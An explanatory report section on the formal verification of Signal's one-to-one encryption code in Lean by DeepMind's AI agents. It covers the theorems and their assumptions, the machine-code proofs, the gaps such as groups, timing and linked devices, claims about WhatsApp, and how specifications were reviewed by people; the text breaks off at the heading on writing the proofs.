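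The definition of freshness has to match the protocol closely. If it counted message 7's key as fresh, the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. If it excluded message 8's key, the proof would be easier and Lean would still accept it, but the theorem would establish less security than Signal provides.

DeepMind's theorem on post-compromise security has a condition of this kind. According to the anoni.net community, the theorem guarantees protection for later messages only if the attacker doesn't actively interfere at the next key update. It therefore doesn't cover the attacker who replaced the ratchet key in message 7 and could then read the conversation indefinitely. Signal's designers promise recovery only from a passive eavesdropper, so the theorem's condition reflects a limit of the protocol.

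### The theorems

*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* puts the number of theorems at ten, but names only forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Other accounts describe more of the results and the models behind them:

| Property | Model | Attacker's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake secrecy | Symbolic | Quantum, but only after the handshake |
| Confidentiality of messages | Computational | Conventional |
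| Authenticity of messages | Computational | Conventional |
| Forward secrecy | Computational | Conventional |
| Post-compromise security | Computational | Conventional |

According to EconoTimes, the computational theorems cover PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet together. This is a stronger result than a separate proof for each. Even if a handshake produces a secret key and a ratchet is secure when it starts from one, the combination could fail, for instance if the program used the same key for two purposes. A proof about the whole conversation has to account for that possibility.

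A symbolic theorem about handshake secrecy generally has this form:

```
For every run of the protocol,
and every session that Alice completes using Bob's identity key:
    if the attacker has not stolen keys that together determine SK,
    then SK is not among the terms that the attacker can derive.
```

"Every run" covers any number of people and sessions, with messages arriving in any order. The next line limits the theorem to sessions in which Alice has finished the handshake and has the right identity key for Bob. The "if" clause excludes thefts that make secrecy impossible, such as the theft of all Bob's private keys when there was no one-time prekey. The conclusion is about SK as a whole, so it doesn't rule out real bytes revealing part of the key. The anoni.net community notes that the symbolic theorems don't show how well the actual bytes stay secret.

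A computational theorem about message keys looks more like this:

```
For every efficient attacker A,
and every fresh message key that A chooses to attack:
    Adv(A) ≤ N × (Adv_DH + Adv_KDF + ...)
```

The first line covers all efficient algorithms. "Fresh" serves the same purpose as the "if" clause in the symbolic theorem. *N* depends on how many sessions and messages there are, since each gives the attacker another target. The terms in brackets are the advantages against the building blocks, and the dots stand for the others the proof relies on. If all these advantages are tiny and *N* isn't enormous, the attacker has almost no chance of telling a message key from random bytes.

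These few lines leave out nearly everything that makes such a theorem precise, including the definitions of a run, a session and a theft. According to the anoni.net community, the specifications and definitions that a reader has to trust in DeepMind's Lean code take up about 18,000 lines. The other 8,000 or so of the 26,000 trusted lines describe how machine code behaves.

### What the theorems assume to be hard

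The computational theorems depend on what EconoTimes calls stated assumptions about cryptographic primitives, the basic building blocks such as hash functions and key exchanges. For a protocol like Signal's, a reduction would normally need assumptions such as these:

| Building block | What an efficient attacker must be unable to do |
|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve Diffie-Hellman | Compute *abG* from *aG* and *bG*, or tell it from a random point |
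| Key encapsulation mechanism | Learn anything about the secret from the public key and ciphertext |
| KDF and HMAC | Tell the output from random bytes without the secret input |
| Message encryption | Learn anything about the text except its length, or alter it unnoticed |
| Signatures | Forge a signature on a new prekey |

Some theorems don't need all the assumptions. If a reduction relies only on Diffie-Hellman for secrecy, it doesn't need to assume that the key encapsulation mechanism is secure.

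Nobody has proved that the elliptic-curve problem is hard, but cryptographers believe it is, because many people have tried for decades to solve it efficiently on ordinary computers and failed. The symbolic theorems make a stronger assumption, that the building blocks are perfect, which usually makes them simpler to prove.

### What the proofs cover against quantum computers

DeepMind's proofs cover PQXDH and SPQR, which are designed to protect Signal conversations from quantum computers. Antipov writes that some of the proofs take a quantum attacker into account, but that they don't fully confirm post-quantum security.

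| What someone with a quantum computer might try | Do the theorems exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Record a handshake today and compute SK years later | Yes, in the symbolic model |
| Interfere with a handshake while already having a quantum computer | No, and PQXDH isn't meant to prevent it |
| Steal a phone's keys, then read messages sent after SPQR has added new secrets | No, though SPQR is meant to prevent it |

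The usual way to represent a future quantum computer in the symbolic model is to add one rule after the handshake has ended:

```
from xG     get x
```

The attacker can now turn every elliptic-curve public key into its private key. For a recorded PQXDH handshake, that gives the attacker DH1, DH2, DH3 and, if there was one, DH4. The attacker still lacks SS, the only other input to SK, which Alice's phone encapsulated for Bob's post-quantum prekey. In this model, getting SS requires Bob's post-quantum private key, which the new rule doesn't reveal. SK therefore stays secret as long as that key does.

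The rule has to come after the handshake because Bob signs his prekeys with an elliptic-curve key. An attacker who had the rule earlier could compute Bob's private identity key and sign a false post-quantum prekey. Alice's phone would accept it and encapsulate SS for the attacker, who could also compute all the Diffie-Hellman results and so derive SK.

Handshake secrecy covers only SK, but there is a simple argument for extending it to the messages. Both ratchets start from SK, and each new root key depends on the previous one and the latest Diffie-Hellman result. A quantum attacker who can compute every Diffie-Hellman result still lacks the first root key, and so can't compute any later one. The argument seems sound if nobody ever steals any keys. It fails after a theft, because the attacker then has a root key and can compute every later one from the Diffie-Hellman results.

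The anoni.net community reports that the computational theorems consider only attackers with conventional computers. Against a quantum attacker, Adv_DH is close to 1, so a bound that includes it is useless. A post-quantum theorem for the handshake would have to get its secrecy from SS instead, and every step of its proof would have to work when the attacker is a quantum algorithm. Some reductions run the attacker, return it to an earlier state and run it again with different inputs. In general, this can't be done with a quantum attacker because reading its state changes it.

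### Why the theorem on SPQR is weaker than SPQR's purpose

SPQR is the part of the Triple Ratchet that is meant to restore secrecy after a theft, even if the thief later gets a quantum computer. According to the anoni.net community, DeepMind's researchers proved only that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the older Double Ratchet. They didn't prove that SPQR restores secrecy in this way.

The difference comes from the way the phones mix a message key from each ratchet into one encryption key. If the Double Ratchet key looks random to the attacker, then so does the encryption key, whatever SPQR supplies and even if the attacker knows it. The same argument would hold if SPQR supplied 32 zero bytes every time, which would add no protection. A theorem that the combination is no weaker than the Double Ratchet therefore gives no evidence that SPQR adds any protection.

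The proof is still worth having because new code can damage existing protection, for instance by mixing the keys wrongly. Signal announced SPQR only in 2025, and its code runs in the same program as the Double Ratchet and handles the same conversations. The proof shows that, under the stated assumptions, adding SPQR didn't make Signal less secure against today's attackers.

To prove post-quantum recovery, researchers would have to follow SPQR's exchange through at least 74 messages, whose chunks may arrive in any order, and work out which secrets the thief could know at each point. They would then have to show that the thief loses access once two new secrets have arrived. A symbolic proof could use the same quantum rule as the handshake proof, while a computational proof would also need a reduction to the security of ML-KEM against quantum attackers.

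That last assumption became more controversial soon after DeepMind's announcement. ML-KEM is a form of lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA* (Ferry, 2026) describes a quantum attack on lattice cryptography that Anthropic had published. Number 10's blog post *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) says the work consists of four papers with proofs in Lean, and warns against overinterpreting them. An attack can be faster for very large keys without being practical against the keys that people use, and Number 10 concludes that the papers don't show that anyone has cracked post-quantum encryption.

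DeepMind's symbolic model defines key encapsulation as perfect, so a practical attack on ML-KEM wouldn't make its theorem false, but the theorem would no longer describe the real handshake. Someone with a quantum computer could then compute SS and the Diffie-Hellman results from a recording of the handshake, and derive SK from them.

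## From the protocol down to machine instructions

A security theorem about the Signal protocol applies to a program only if it follows the protocol. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore had to connect their theorems to Signal's software. They connected them to a compiled file of processor instructions rather than to the Rust code that Signal's programmers wrote.

### The file that the proof is about

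The researchers took libsignal version 0.105.4 and spqr, a separate library with Signal's code for the Sparse Post-Quantum Ratchet. A library's functions run only when a program calls them. On a phone, that program is the Signal app, most of which has nothing to do with encryption. The researchers instead used a much smaller program, the harness, which sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages from the command line. Antipov gives its name as libsignal-cli.

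They compiled everything with the standard Rust compiler for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that nearly all current phones use. According to Antipov, the proof covers about 560 kilobytes of code, or 140,000 instructions. The two figures agree, since every AArch64 instruction is four bytes long. The 6.5 million lines of Lean average about 46 lines per instruction, although some of them are about the protocol's security rather than individual instructions.

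Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that they left libsignal's code unmodified. Researchers often rewrite the awkward parts of a program before verifying it, or write a new program that is easier to reason about, and the resulting proof then covers software that few people run.

Nobody has this exact file on their phone, because Signal's developers compile the library separately for Android and iPhones, which produces different instructions. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports that the researchers expect their results to carry over to the mobile apps if those run the protocol code unchanged. That expectation seems reasonable for mistakes in the Rust code, which all the versions share. It is less certain for mistakes that a compiler introduces, because those could affect one version and not another.

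### Why a proof about the design is not enough

DeepMind's announcement, as 日本時事新聞 summarises it, notes that real vulnerabilities often lie between a protocol's design and its code.

For example, Signal's design requires Alice's phone to stop if the signature on Bob's prekey is wrong. Suppose a programmer calls the function that checks the signature but forgets to check the result. Every test with an honest server still passes, because the prekeys are correctly signed, and the proof about the design is still valid. But a dishonest server can give Alice forged prekeys, and the program will use them.

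Microsoft's list of small but serious errors also includes incorrect state transitions, in which a program moves to the wrong stage of a protocol. Signal's design requires a phone to discard any changes caused by a message that turns out to be forged. If a program saved its new ratchet keys before checking the message, an attacker could break off a conversation with a single forgery, because the two phones' keys would no longer match.

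### Why a proof about source code trusts the compiler

Researchers can avoid both problems by proving that the source code follows the design, for instance with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust into Lean. Such a proof assumes that the compiler produces instructions that do the same thing as the source code. But the Rust compiler and LLVM, the toolkit it uses to produce machine code, contain millions of lines of code and have bugs.

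Even a compiler without bugs can remove code that erases secret keys. Suppose a function copies a message key into temporary memory, decrypts the message and then writes zeros over the copy. If the program never reads that memory again, the compiler may remove the instructions that write the zeros to save time. Most languages permit this because it doesn't affect the program's results, but it leaves the key in memory for a thief to find. Programmers who know about the problem use special commands that the compiler must keep. DeepMind's theorems don't cover secrets that remain in memory, so they don't show whether libsignal always erases its keys.

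In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a malicious compiler that would add a secret password to the program that checks logins. It would also recognise when it was compiling a new compiler, and add the same trick to that. Anyone who read the source code of either program would find nothing wrong.

A proof about the compiled file doesn't depend on the compiler. If a compiler's bug or back door made one of the stated properties false, nobody could prove that property of the file. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives two more reasons for proving properties of the compiled file, based on a project at the security firm Zellic. The same method covers programs in any language, including code written directly as machine instructions. The definitions people have to trust are also simpler, because a processor's instructions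 are easier to define than a programming language. Rust, for example, has no complete official definition in mathematical form.

Another approach is to verify the compiler itself. Researchers have done this for C with CompCert, which has a proof that its output behaves like the source code. That one proof covers every program CompCert compiles. The standard Rust compiler has no such proof, so DeepMind's team would have had to write one or compile Signal's code with a compiler that Signal doesn't use.

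The main drawback of verifying the compiled file is a longer proof. Leip compares two versions of strcmp, a standard function that compares two pieces of text. The version from a simple library compiled for RISC-V processors has 14 instructions, four of them jumps to another place in the code. The version Zellic had to verify, which programmers had optimised for recent x86 processors, has 316 instructions and 45 jumps. In *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*, Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues also describe verifying such code against a realistic processor model as challenging, but note that cryptography relies on this kind of verification to reduce what people must trust.

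The proof also applies to only one file. Changing a line of Rust or switching to a newer compiler can put values in different registers and move functions to different addresses. Someone then has to repair the proof or write a new one, even if the change didn't affect security.

### One instruction as a change of state

A proof about machine instructions requires a machine-code semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what each instruction does. The definition begins with the processor's state. On AArch64, the state includes 31 general registers, x0 to x30, each holding a 64-bit number, and the program counter, pc, which holds the address of the next instruction. It also includes a stack pointer, four one-bit flags that record facts such as whether two numbers were equal, a set of larger registers, and the memory, with one byte at each address.

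The midpoint program, which adds two numbers and halves the sum, takes three instructions:

```
address  code       instruction      change of state
4096     8B010000   add x0, x0, x1   x0 := (x0 + x1) mod 2^64,   pc := pc + 4
4100     D341FC00   lsr x0, x0, #1   x0 := x0 / 2, rounded down, pc := pc + 4
4104     D65F03C0   ret              pc := x30
```

The code column shows the four bytes of each instruction as a hexadecimal number. The file contains only these bytes, so the semantics needs a decoder to identify the instructions they represent. The decoder has to be exactly right, because changing one bit of the first instruction gives CB010000, which subtracts instead of adding.

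By convention, the caller puts the two inputs in x0 and x1 and the address to return to in x30. With inputs 10 and 7 and return address 8192, the state changes like this:

| | pc | x0 | x1 | x30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4096 | 10 | 7 | 8192 |
| After add | 4100 | 17 | 7 | 8192 |
| After lsr | 4104 | 8 | 7 | 8192 |
| After ret | 8192 | 8 | 7 | 8192 |

This is only a test with one pair of numbers. A theorem about the routine has a precondition, which must be true before it runs, and a postcondition, which is then true afterwards. The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced this way of reasoning about programs in 1969. Here the theorem could be:

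```
Precondition:   the three instructions are in memory from address 4096,
                pc = 4096, x0 = a, x1 = b, x30 = r,
                a < 2^63 and b < 2^63
Postcondition:  pc = r, x0 = (a + b) / 2, rounded down,
                and nothing else in the state has changed
```

The proof follows the same three steps with *a* and *b* in place of 10 and 7. After the first instruction, x0 is (*a* + *b*) mod 2^64. Both numbers are below 2^63, so their sum is below 2^64 and the "mod" makes no difference. The second instruction halves the sum, and the third returns to the caller. These steps cover all 2^126 pairs of allowed inputs.

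The last line of the postcondition is called a frame condition. Without it, the theorem could hold even if the routine overwrote a key elsewhere in memory, as long as it returned the right midpoint.

Some theorems of this kind guarantee that a program finishes, while others only describe what is true if it does. Leip's theorem about a small Linux program allows it to crash during startup but limits what it may output before crashing. That is often enough for security, because a program can crash without revealing anything.

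### Loops and overlapping memory

A proof about a loop that may run any number of times needs induction, because following the instructions one at a time doesn't work. Suppose a loop copies a 32-byte key, one byte per round. The claim could be that after *i* rounds, the first *i* bytes of the copy match the key and nothing else has changed. This is true when *i* is 0. If each round keeps it true, the whole key has been copied when *i* reaches 32.

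However, a round doesn't always keep it true. Suppose the key is at addresses 5000 to 5031 and the copy is to start at 5016. The first round writes to address 5016, which holds the key's 17th byte, before the loop has copied that byte. The copy ends up containing the first half of the key twice. The theorem therefore needs a precondition that the two areas of memory don't overlap, and the proof for every function that calls this one has to establish that precondition.

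Rust's rules prevent most such overlaps, and the compiler rejects ordinary code that breaks them. The compiled file doesn't contain those rules, so a proof about it has to establish again, from addresses alone, that each write leaves other important data intact. There are 140,000 instructions, many of which write to memory, so this probably accounts for a good part of the proof's length.

### Whether the definitions match a real processor

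DeepMind's description of machine code is about 8,000 lines long, and Lean cannot check it against an ARM chip. If those lines defined addition without the "mod 2^64", Lean would accept a proof that the midpoint routine is correct for all inputs, even though the routine fails for some inputs on every real processor.

One way to find such errors is to run the same instructions on a real processor and in the Lean model, then compare the results. Reservoir's *LNSym* page describes a Lean model of ARM machine code that includes such tests. They run only on an AArch64 computer, and the default command sets the number of tests to 20. These tests can still miss errors, since pairs of ordinary numbers would never reveal a missing "mod 2^64". Another approach is to derive the definitions from ARM's published machine-readable specification, though the translation could still introduce mistakes. Neither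 the abstract of DeepMind's paper nor the press coverage explains how the team checked its own definitions.

The definitions can leave out any kind of ARM instruction that the file doesn't use, along with most of what concerns the operating system. Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, also lists a package for arithmetic on large numbers that includes a model of an ARM processor. The model has separate files for the processor's state, the types of instruction, the decoder, and a loader that reads compiled files.

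Mistakes in the definitions, like mistakes in a theorem's statement, are dangerous when they make a proof too easy. For example, a model might stop partway through a run when it reaches an instruction it doesn't define. If the theorem covers only runs that finish, it is automatically true of every run that reaches that instruction, whatever the rest of the code does.

### From functions to security

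A theorem about one function can serve as a step in the proof of another. Signal's hash chain replaces each chain key with the next one and produces a message key. A theorem about the function that does this might be:

```
Precondition:   the 32 bytes at address p are the chain key ck,
                and the 32 bytes at address q don't overlap them
Postcondition:  the 32 bytes at q are HMAC(ck, 1),
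                the 32 bytes at p are HMAC(ck, 2),
                and no other stored data has changed
```

A proof about the code that decrypts a message can use this theorem without repeating the analysis of the function's instructions. It only has to show that the precondition is true when the function is called. DeepMind's researchers did not verify the machine code of the underlying cryptographic functions, so the proof relies on a specification of what those functions return.

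Goldberg, Levit and colleagues (2023) had already used Lean 3, an earlier version of the language, to prove theorems about compiled functions. The functions run on Cairo, a processor architecture for blockchain applications, and include calculations on an elliptic curve. Such theorems show that a function computes the right result, but not that it keeps keys secret from an attacker.

For that, the functions have to be connected to the steps of the protocol. In the protocol's description, a session is a mathematical object that contains a root key, some chain keys, message numbers and so on. In the program, it is a collection of bytes. The researcher defines which bytes represent which session, then proves that the program and the protocol change it in the same way:

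```
bytes representing S    --- the code runs --->     bytes representing S'
         |                                                  |
     session S          --- protocol step --->          session S'
```

Suppose Bob's phone is waiting for message 3 and message 4 arrives first. The protocol requires the new session S' to contain a stored key for message 3 and to expect message 5 next. If the code stored that key under the wrong number, the resulting bytes would represent a session other than S', and the proof would fail. If the code matches the protocol at every step, then by induction it matches over a conversation of any length.

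The security theorem comes last. In the computational game, a challenger plays the honest users by following the protocol's description. Suppose the compiled program takes over this part. If it sends exactly the same bytes as the description would, given the same inputs and random numbers, the attacker sees no difference and can do no better than before:

```
Adv(A against the program) = Adv(A against the protocol)
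                           ≤ N × (Adv_DH + Adv_KDF + ...)
```

The equation depends on the proof covering everything the program sends. Suppose a programmer had left in debugging code that attached the current key to each message. The stored sessions would still be correct and every message would still decrypt, but anyone on the network could read the conversation. A proof that compared only the stored sessions would miss this.

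The equation also doesn't describe how long the program takes, which can reveal something about a key. A postcondition describes a single run, but showing that the time doesn't depend on the key requires comparing two runs with different keys. Mazzucato and colleagues developed their logic for such comparisons, but DeepMind's theorems don't cover timing.

A symbolic theorem also requires the researcher to decide which bytes represent which term. For example, 32 bytes in memory might represent hash(x). Nasrabadi (2025) had worked on the same problem in a doctoral thesis at Saarland University on CryptoBap, a framework for proving security properties directly about the machine code of protocols on ARM and RISC-V processors. DeepMind's researchers apparently used Lean for the whole chain, from individual instructions to the security theorems. According to 日本時事新聞, Signal's chief technology officer,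 Ehren Kret, called the automatic translation of real code into Lean theorems a major breakthrough because matching code to a cryptographic design had previously taken a lot of manual work.

Chaudhuri and colleagues call the results for the compiled file "binary-level guarantees". *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* reports that these guarantees apply only when each person uses a single device. They therefore don't cover someone who uses Signal on both a phone and a laptop.

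The two old bugs that violated symbolic theorems are some evidence that the chain reaches the machine instructions, because the researchers restored them in compiled test versions of the program, EconoTimes reports. The protocol's design was the same in every version, so a theorem about the design alone would have held with or without the bugs.

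## What the theorems assume and what they leave out

DeepMind's theorems about libsignal hold only under certain conditions, and they leave out many parts of Signal. If a condition is false for some user, the theorems guarantee that person nothing, even about one-to-one messages. The theorems also don't cover group chats, so the group code may have flaws, but this omission doesn't weaken the guarantee for one-to-one messages. Press accounts usually list both kinds of limit together.

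*Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* reports that the theorems assume the underlying mathematical problems are hard. They also assume that the code of the cryptographic primitives does what its specification states, that each person uses a single device, and that both people have each other's real identity keys from the start.

### Correct code for the primitives

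DeepMind's researchers didn't verify the code of the primitives. Users would notice many mistakes in that code. If Alice's phone computed a wrong Diffie-Hellman result and Bob's phone computed the right one, they would have different session keys, and Alice's first message wouldn't decrypt. A mistake that both phones make in the same way is more dangerous. If the code for HMAC ignored all but the first four bytes of the key, both phones would still derive the same message keys and the conversation would look normal, but an attacker could find a message key by trying about 4 billion (2^32) possibilities. Standard test cases would reveal a mistake this crude, but they could miss one that affects only rare inputs.

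Other researchers verify the kind of function that DeepMind's team assumed to be correct. Microsoft's work on SymCrypt, its own cryptographic library, is one example. Similar proofs for the functions in libsignal would remove the need for that assumption.

### One device each

Linking a laptop to a Signal account breaks the second condition. Signal sets up a separate session for each pair of devices, and Said and colleagues describe linked devices as essentially independent partners in the protocol. If Bob has a phone and a laptop, Alice's phone encrypts each message to him twice, once for each device.

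Both sessions follow the same rules, so Bob's laptop probably doesn't weaken his phone's session. But an attacker now needs to break into only one of the two devices to read what Alice writes. Suppose a thief copies the laptop's keys, and Bob then answers Alice only from his phone. The phone's session is safe, but the laptop's session can't recover until the laptop and Alice's phone have exchanged new ratchet keys. Until then, the thief can read every message Alice sends.

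An attacker may also be able to link a device to Bob's account. Alice's phone would then encrypt her messages for the attacker's device as if it were one of Bob's, and each session could still have all four properties. Antipov mentions a known case in which a stranger's device gained access to a protected chat without anyone breaking the cryptography.

### The right identity keys

When Alice starts a chat, her phone asks Signal's server for the public key for Bob's phone number. *How Trail of Bits helps verify the integrity of your Signal chats* (Hess, 2026) points out that a compromised server could return an attacker's key instead. The handshake would still succeed, but Alice would share her session key with the attacker. The attacker could then set up another session with Bob and read all the messages while passing them along.

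Until recently, Alice and Bob could detect a false key from the server only by comparing safety numbers, which are derived from their identity keys. In August 2026 Signal introduced Automatic Key Verification, which Hess calls a form of key transparency. In such a system, the service keeps a log of users' keys. Alice's phone checks that the key it received for Bob is in the log, Bob's phone checks that the log has the right key for Bob, and outside auditors check that the service doesn't show different logs to different people. A server that gave Alice a false key would therefore risk discovery.

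Hess's employer, the security firm Trail of Bits, runs one of the three auditors with software it wrote from scratch. *Automatic key verification* (Constantin, 2026) names the internet company Cloudflare as another. The feature makes DeepMind's condition more likely to be true in practice, but Antipov notes that AlphaProof Code didn't assess how the feature works in the finished app.

### Key generation

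DeepMind's researchers didn't verify the code that generates keys. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists this as out of scope, but secure key generation is more like a condition for secrecy, because no message is secret if an attacker can guess the private keys.

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites a failure of this kind that developers of Debian, a Linux system, announced in 2008. A change to Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, had left the running process's ID number as almost the only source of randomness. Only about 32,768 such numbers were possible, so an attacker could generate all the likely keys in advance. The cryptographic algorithms were sound, and programs that used the weak keys appeared to work normally.

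A similar fault in Signal would do particular damage to post-compromise security, which depends on new keys that the thief can't predict.

### Groups, senders and servers

The paper leaves group messaging for future work, according to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*. A theorem about groups would need to cover further properties, such as that someone who leaves a group can't read later messages.

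Signal also encrypts group messages differently. Each member's phone creates a "sender key", sends it to the other members through one-to-one sessions, and then encrypts each group message only once. DeepMind's theorems are relevant to the distribution of sender keys, but not to their later use. The chain of keys that starts from a sender key has no Diffie-Hellman step, so a thief who copies the sender key can read that member's later group messages until the phone creates a new one.

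The proof also leaves out sealed sender, which hides from Signal's server who sent a message. If sealed sender failed, the server could learn that Alice had written to Bob, but not what she wrote, and this wouldn't violate any of the four properties. Said and colleagues included sealed sender in their own model of Signal but didn't prove that it hides the sender. To do that, they would have had to show that the server can't tell a run in which Alice sends the message from one in which somebody else does.

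The proof also leaves out server-side protocols. This matters little for the secrecy of messages, because the attacker in DeepMind's theorems already controls the servers. It matters more for what Signal knows about its users. The anoni.net community reports that in October 2026 the US Attorney's Office in Washington demanded information about four phone numbers. Only one had a Signal account, and Signal handed over the time the account was created and the date it last connected. Signal had little to hand over because its policy is to store little, and no theorem about libsignal can guarantee that policy.

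### Timing, power and memory

Suppose a program checks a 16-byte authentication code one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. A guess with more correct bytes at the start takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure this difference in time can find the code byte by byte, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 attempts instead of up to 2^128.

Programmers avoid timing leaks by writing comparisons that always take the same time. DeepMind's theorems don't show whether libsignal's code does this, or whether someone with the right equipment could learn a key from a phone's power use. Nasrabadi's thesis on the machine code of protocols treats leaks through a processor's internal workings as a separate problem.

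The theorems also don't rule out leftover copies of keys in memory, and code that has the four properties can still crash. If a malformed message crashed Bob's app, he might miss other messages, but the attacker wouldn't learn a key. *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) gives crashes as one reason not to read the result as proof that Signal has no bugs.

### The apps, later versions and theft at the phone

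The proof covers only one compiled file, and Signal's programmers change the library often. The April 2026 version of Signal Desktop that Said and colleagues examined used libsignal 0.88.1, while DeepMind's November proof concerned version 0.105.4. Even if most of the code stays the same between releases, a single changed line can introduce a flaw.

The Android and iPhone apps contain much that the harness doesn't, such as notifications and stored chat histories. Signal Desktop keeps its session keys in an encrypted database. On Linux, Said and colleagues recovered the key to that database from the same computer and read the session keys to follow existing conversations in their own tests. Malicious software with the same access could presumably do this too.

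Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) write in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that secure messaging depends on the assumption that the content at each end is private to the people in the conversation. DeepMind's attacker can steal the keys of a session, but the theorems don't cover someone who picks up an unlocked phone or installs software that records the screen. An attacker who can see the screen can read messages without breaking the encryption. Encryption still stops everyone who can only watch the network, so a reader commenting on Schneier's post went too far in writing that without security at the endpoints "you've got worse than nothing."

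### The headline about WhatsApp

In its headline, 9to5Mac presented the proof as covering WhatsApp as well as Signal. WIRED, in a passage Schneier quotes, more cautiously called the work further validation of the cryptography that protects Signal, Google Messages and WhatsApp. Even WIRED's claim depends on how much the apps have in common.

Said and colleagues tested two of them, Signal Desktop and a version of WhatsApp Web from November 2025, which uses a modified copy of libsignal. They made each app log its cryptographic calculations and network messages. A program called SpecMon then checked the log against a symbolic model of the protocol and reported any event that the model didn't allow. The researchers also gave closely related versions of these models to Tamarin, a tool for symbolic proofs, which proved authentication and the secrecy of the first key in both.

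In the main tests, SpecMon followed 995 sending and receiving events in Signal Desktop and 418 in WhatsApp Web, and all of them fitted the models. When the researchers deliberately introduced faults, SpecMon detected an app skipping the signature check on a prekey, but not an app hiding a secret key in the text of an ordinary message. Such monitoring can miss errors in situations the tests don't reach, whereas DeepMind's theorems cover every run. But the theorems are about a harness, while Said and colleagues examined apps that people use.

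The comparison showed that Signal Desktop encrypts read receipts with the Double Ratchet, so they can carry new ratchet keys, while WhatsApp Web sends them outside it.

This could affect how soon a conversation becomes secure again after someone steals its keys. Suppose an attacker copies the keys on Bob's device and then only listens, while Bob sends five messages and Alice reads each one without writing back. With Signal, Alice's first encrypted receipt brings a new key, Bob's device responds with a new key of its own, and the attacker can't read the messages that follow. WhatsApp Web's receipts don't change any keys, so the attacker can read all five messages. Said and colleagues don't conclude that WhatsApp is less secure, and they don't demonstrate an attack. Recovery also depends on how long old keys stay in memory and storage, which they didn't observe.

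WhatsApp Web also lacked sealed sender and still used the older X3DH handshake instead of PQXDH. DeepMind's handshake theorem is about PQXDH, so it gives less support to WhatsApp than readers might assume from the shared name "Signal protocol".

The 9to5Mac headline is wrong about WhatsApp. *Formal Analysis of Multi-Device Group Messaging in WhatsApp* (Albrecht, Dowling and Jones, 2025) works out how the app's group messaging operates from limited public documentation and reverse engineering, then proves what security that design provides. This paper and the work of Said and colleagues are better evidence about WhatsApp than anything in DeepMind's proof, though neither proves that WhatsApp's code is free of security flaws.

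### Common claims about the proof

| Claim | Does the proof support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Signal's code for one-to-one chats has the main security properties its designers intended" | Supported | This is what the theorems establish for one compiled program, under the stated conditions |
| "The researchers found no new flaws in Signal" | Partly supported | True of the parts they verified |
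| "Signal's servers can't read my messages" | Partly supported | One-to-one chats only, and only if both people have the right identity keys |
| "Messages I've deleted stay secret if someone steals my keys" | Partly supported | A copy of the message or its key may remain on either person's device |
| "Signal is safe from quantum computers" | Partly supported | The proof covers the secrecy of recorded handshakes, but not recovery after a theft |
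| "Signal has no bugs" | Not supported | The theorems exclude only bugs that violate the stated properties |
| "The proof shows that my group chats are private" | Not supported | Groups use another method of encryption, which the researchers didn't verify |
| "Nobody can find out whom I write to" | Not supported | The proof leaves out sealed sender and the servers |
| "The proof shows that the Signal app on my phone is secure" | Not supported | The researchers verified a different program, though the app may contain much of the same code |
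| "The proof shows that WhatsApp is secure" | Not supported | WhatsApp runs its own software |

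## How the AI agents wrote the specifications and the proofs

In DeepMind's project, people decided what the theorems should state and AI agents wrote the proofs. Chaudhuri and colleagues divide their description of AlphaProof Code into four stages:

| Stage | Who or what acts | What goes in | What comes out | Grounds for rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification writing | Researchers and an AI agent | Signal's security goals | Definitions and theorem statements in Lean | They don't express the intended goal |
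| Machine-code semantics | A fixed set of definitions | The compiled file | What each instruction does to the processor's state | The definitions don't match a real ARM processor |
| Proof synthesis | A team of AI agents | The approved specifications and the semantics | Proposed proofs | A step doesn't follow, or a claim remains unproved |
| Gatekeeping | An automatic check that uses Lean's kernel | A proposed proof | An accepted proof | It is incomplete, or it proves something other than the approved theorem |

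### Writing the specifications

The researchers worked with AI models to turn Signal's security goals into mathematical specifications, and human experts reviewed every one, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena*. Antipov says the models included Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released in the same week as the Signal proof, and Claude Opus 5.5, from Google's competitor Anthropic. Antipov doesn't explain how the two models shared the work.

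Turning a goal into a specification takes more than translation, because ordinary language leaves cases open. Suppose the goal is that old messages stay secret if a thief copies the keys on Bob's phone. A first draft might be:

```
If the thief copies the phone's state after message n,
then the keys of messages 1 to n stay secret.
```

This is false. If message 3 is late, Bob's phone may still be storing that message's key when the thief arrives. A better draft would guarantee secrecy only for keys that the phone has already deleted. An AI model can write such drafts quickly and may account for the late message, but a person has to decide whether the narrower guarantee is what Signal's designers intended.

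Ganglani reports that the experts finished their review before any proof work began. The agents that wrote the proofs could not change an approved specification. If one of them had found that an approved statement was false, people would have had to approve a new one.

Gemini Carbon worked on both the specifications and the proofs, although Ganglani describes one set of models writing specifications and a different set writing proofs. Claude seems to be the only model that worked on specifications but not proofs. The overlap doesn't weaken the proofs, since Lean checks them whoever wrote them. But a model that misunderstood one of Signal's goals could have written a mistaken specification and then a valid proof that the code met it. Human review was the main protection against that.

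### Fixing what the machine code means

The second stage supplies about 8,000 lines of definitions of ARM instructions. To prove something about a function, an agent has to start from the bytes in the compiled file and use these definitions to work out what those bytes do. This prevents the agents from reasoning about an idealised version of libsignal. If a function skips a signature check, an agent cannot prove that the function performs one.

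Most of the specifications are useful only for Signal, but researchers could use the same machine-code semantics for other programs compiled for AArch64, as long as it covers their instructions. In the paper's abstract, the semantics is described as a component of the framework, with no mention of whether people or AI agents wrote it.

### Writing the proofs

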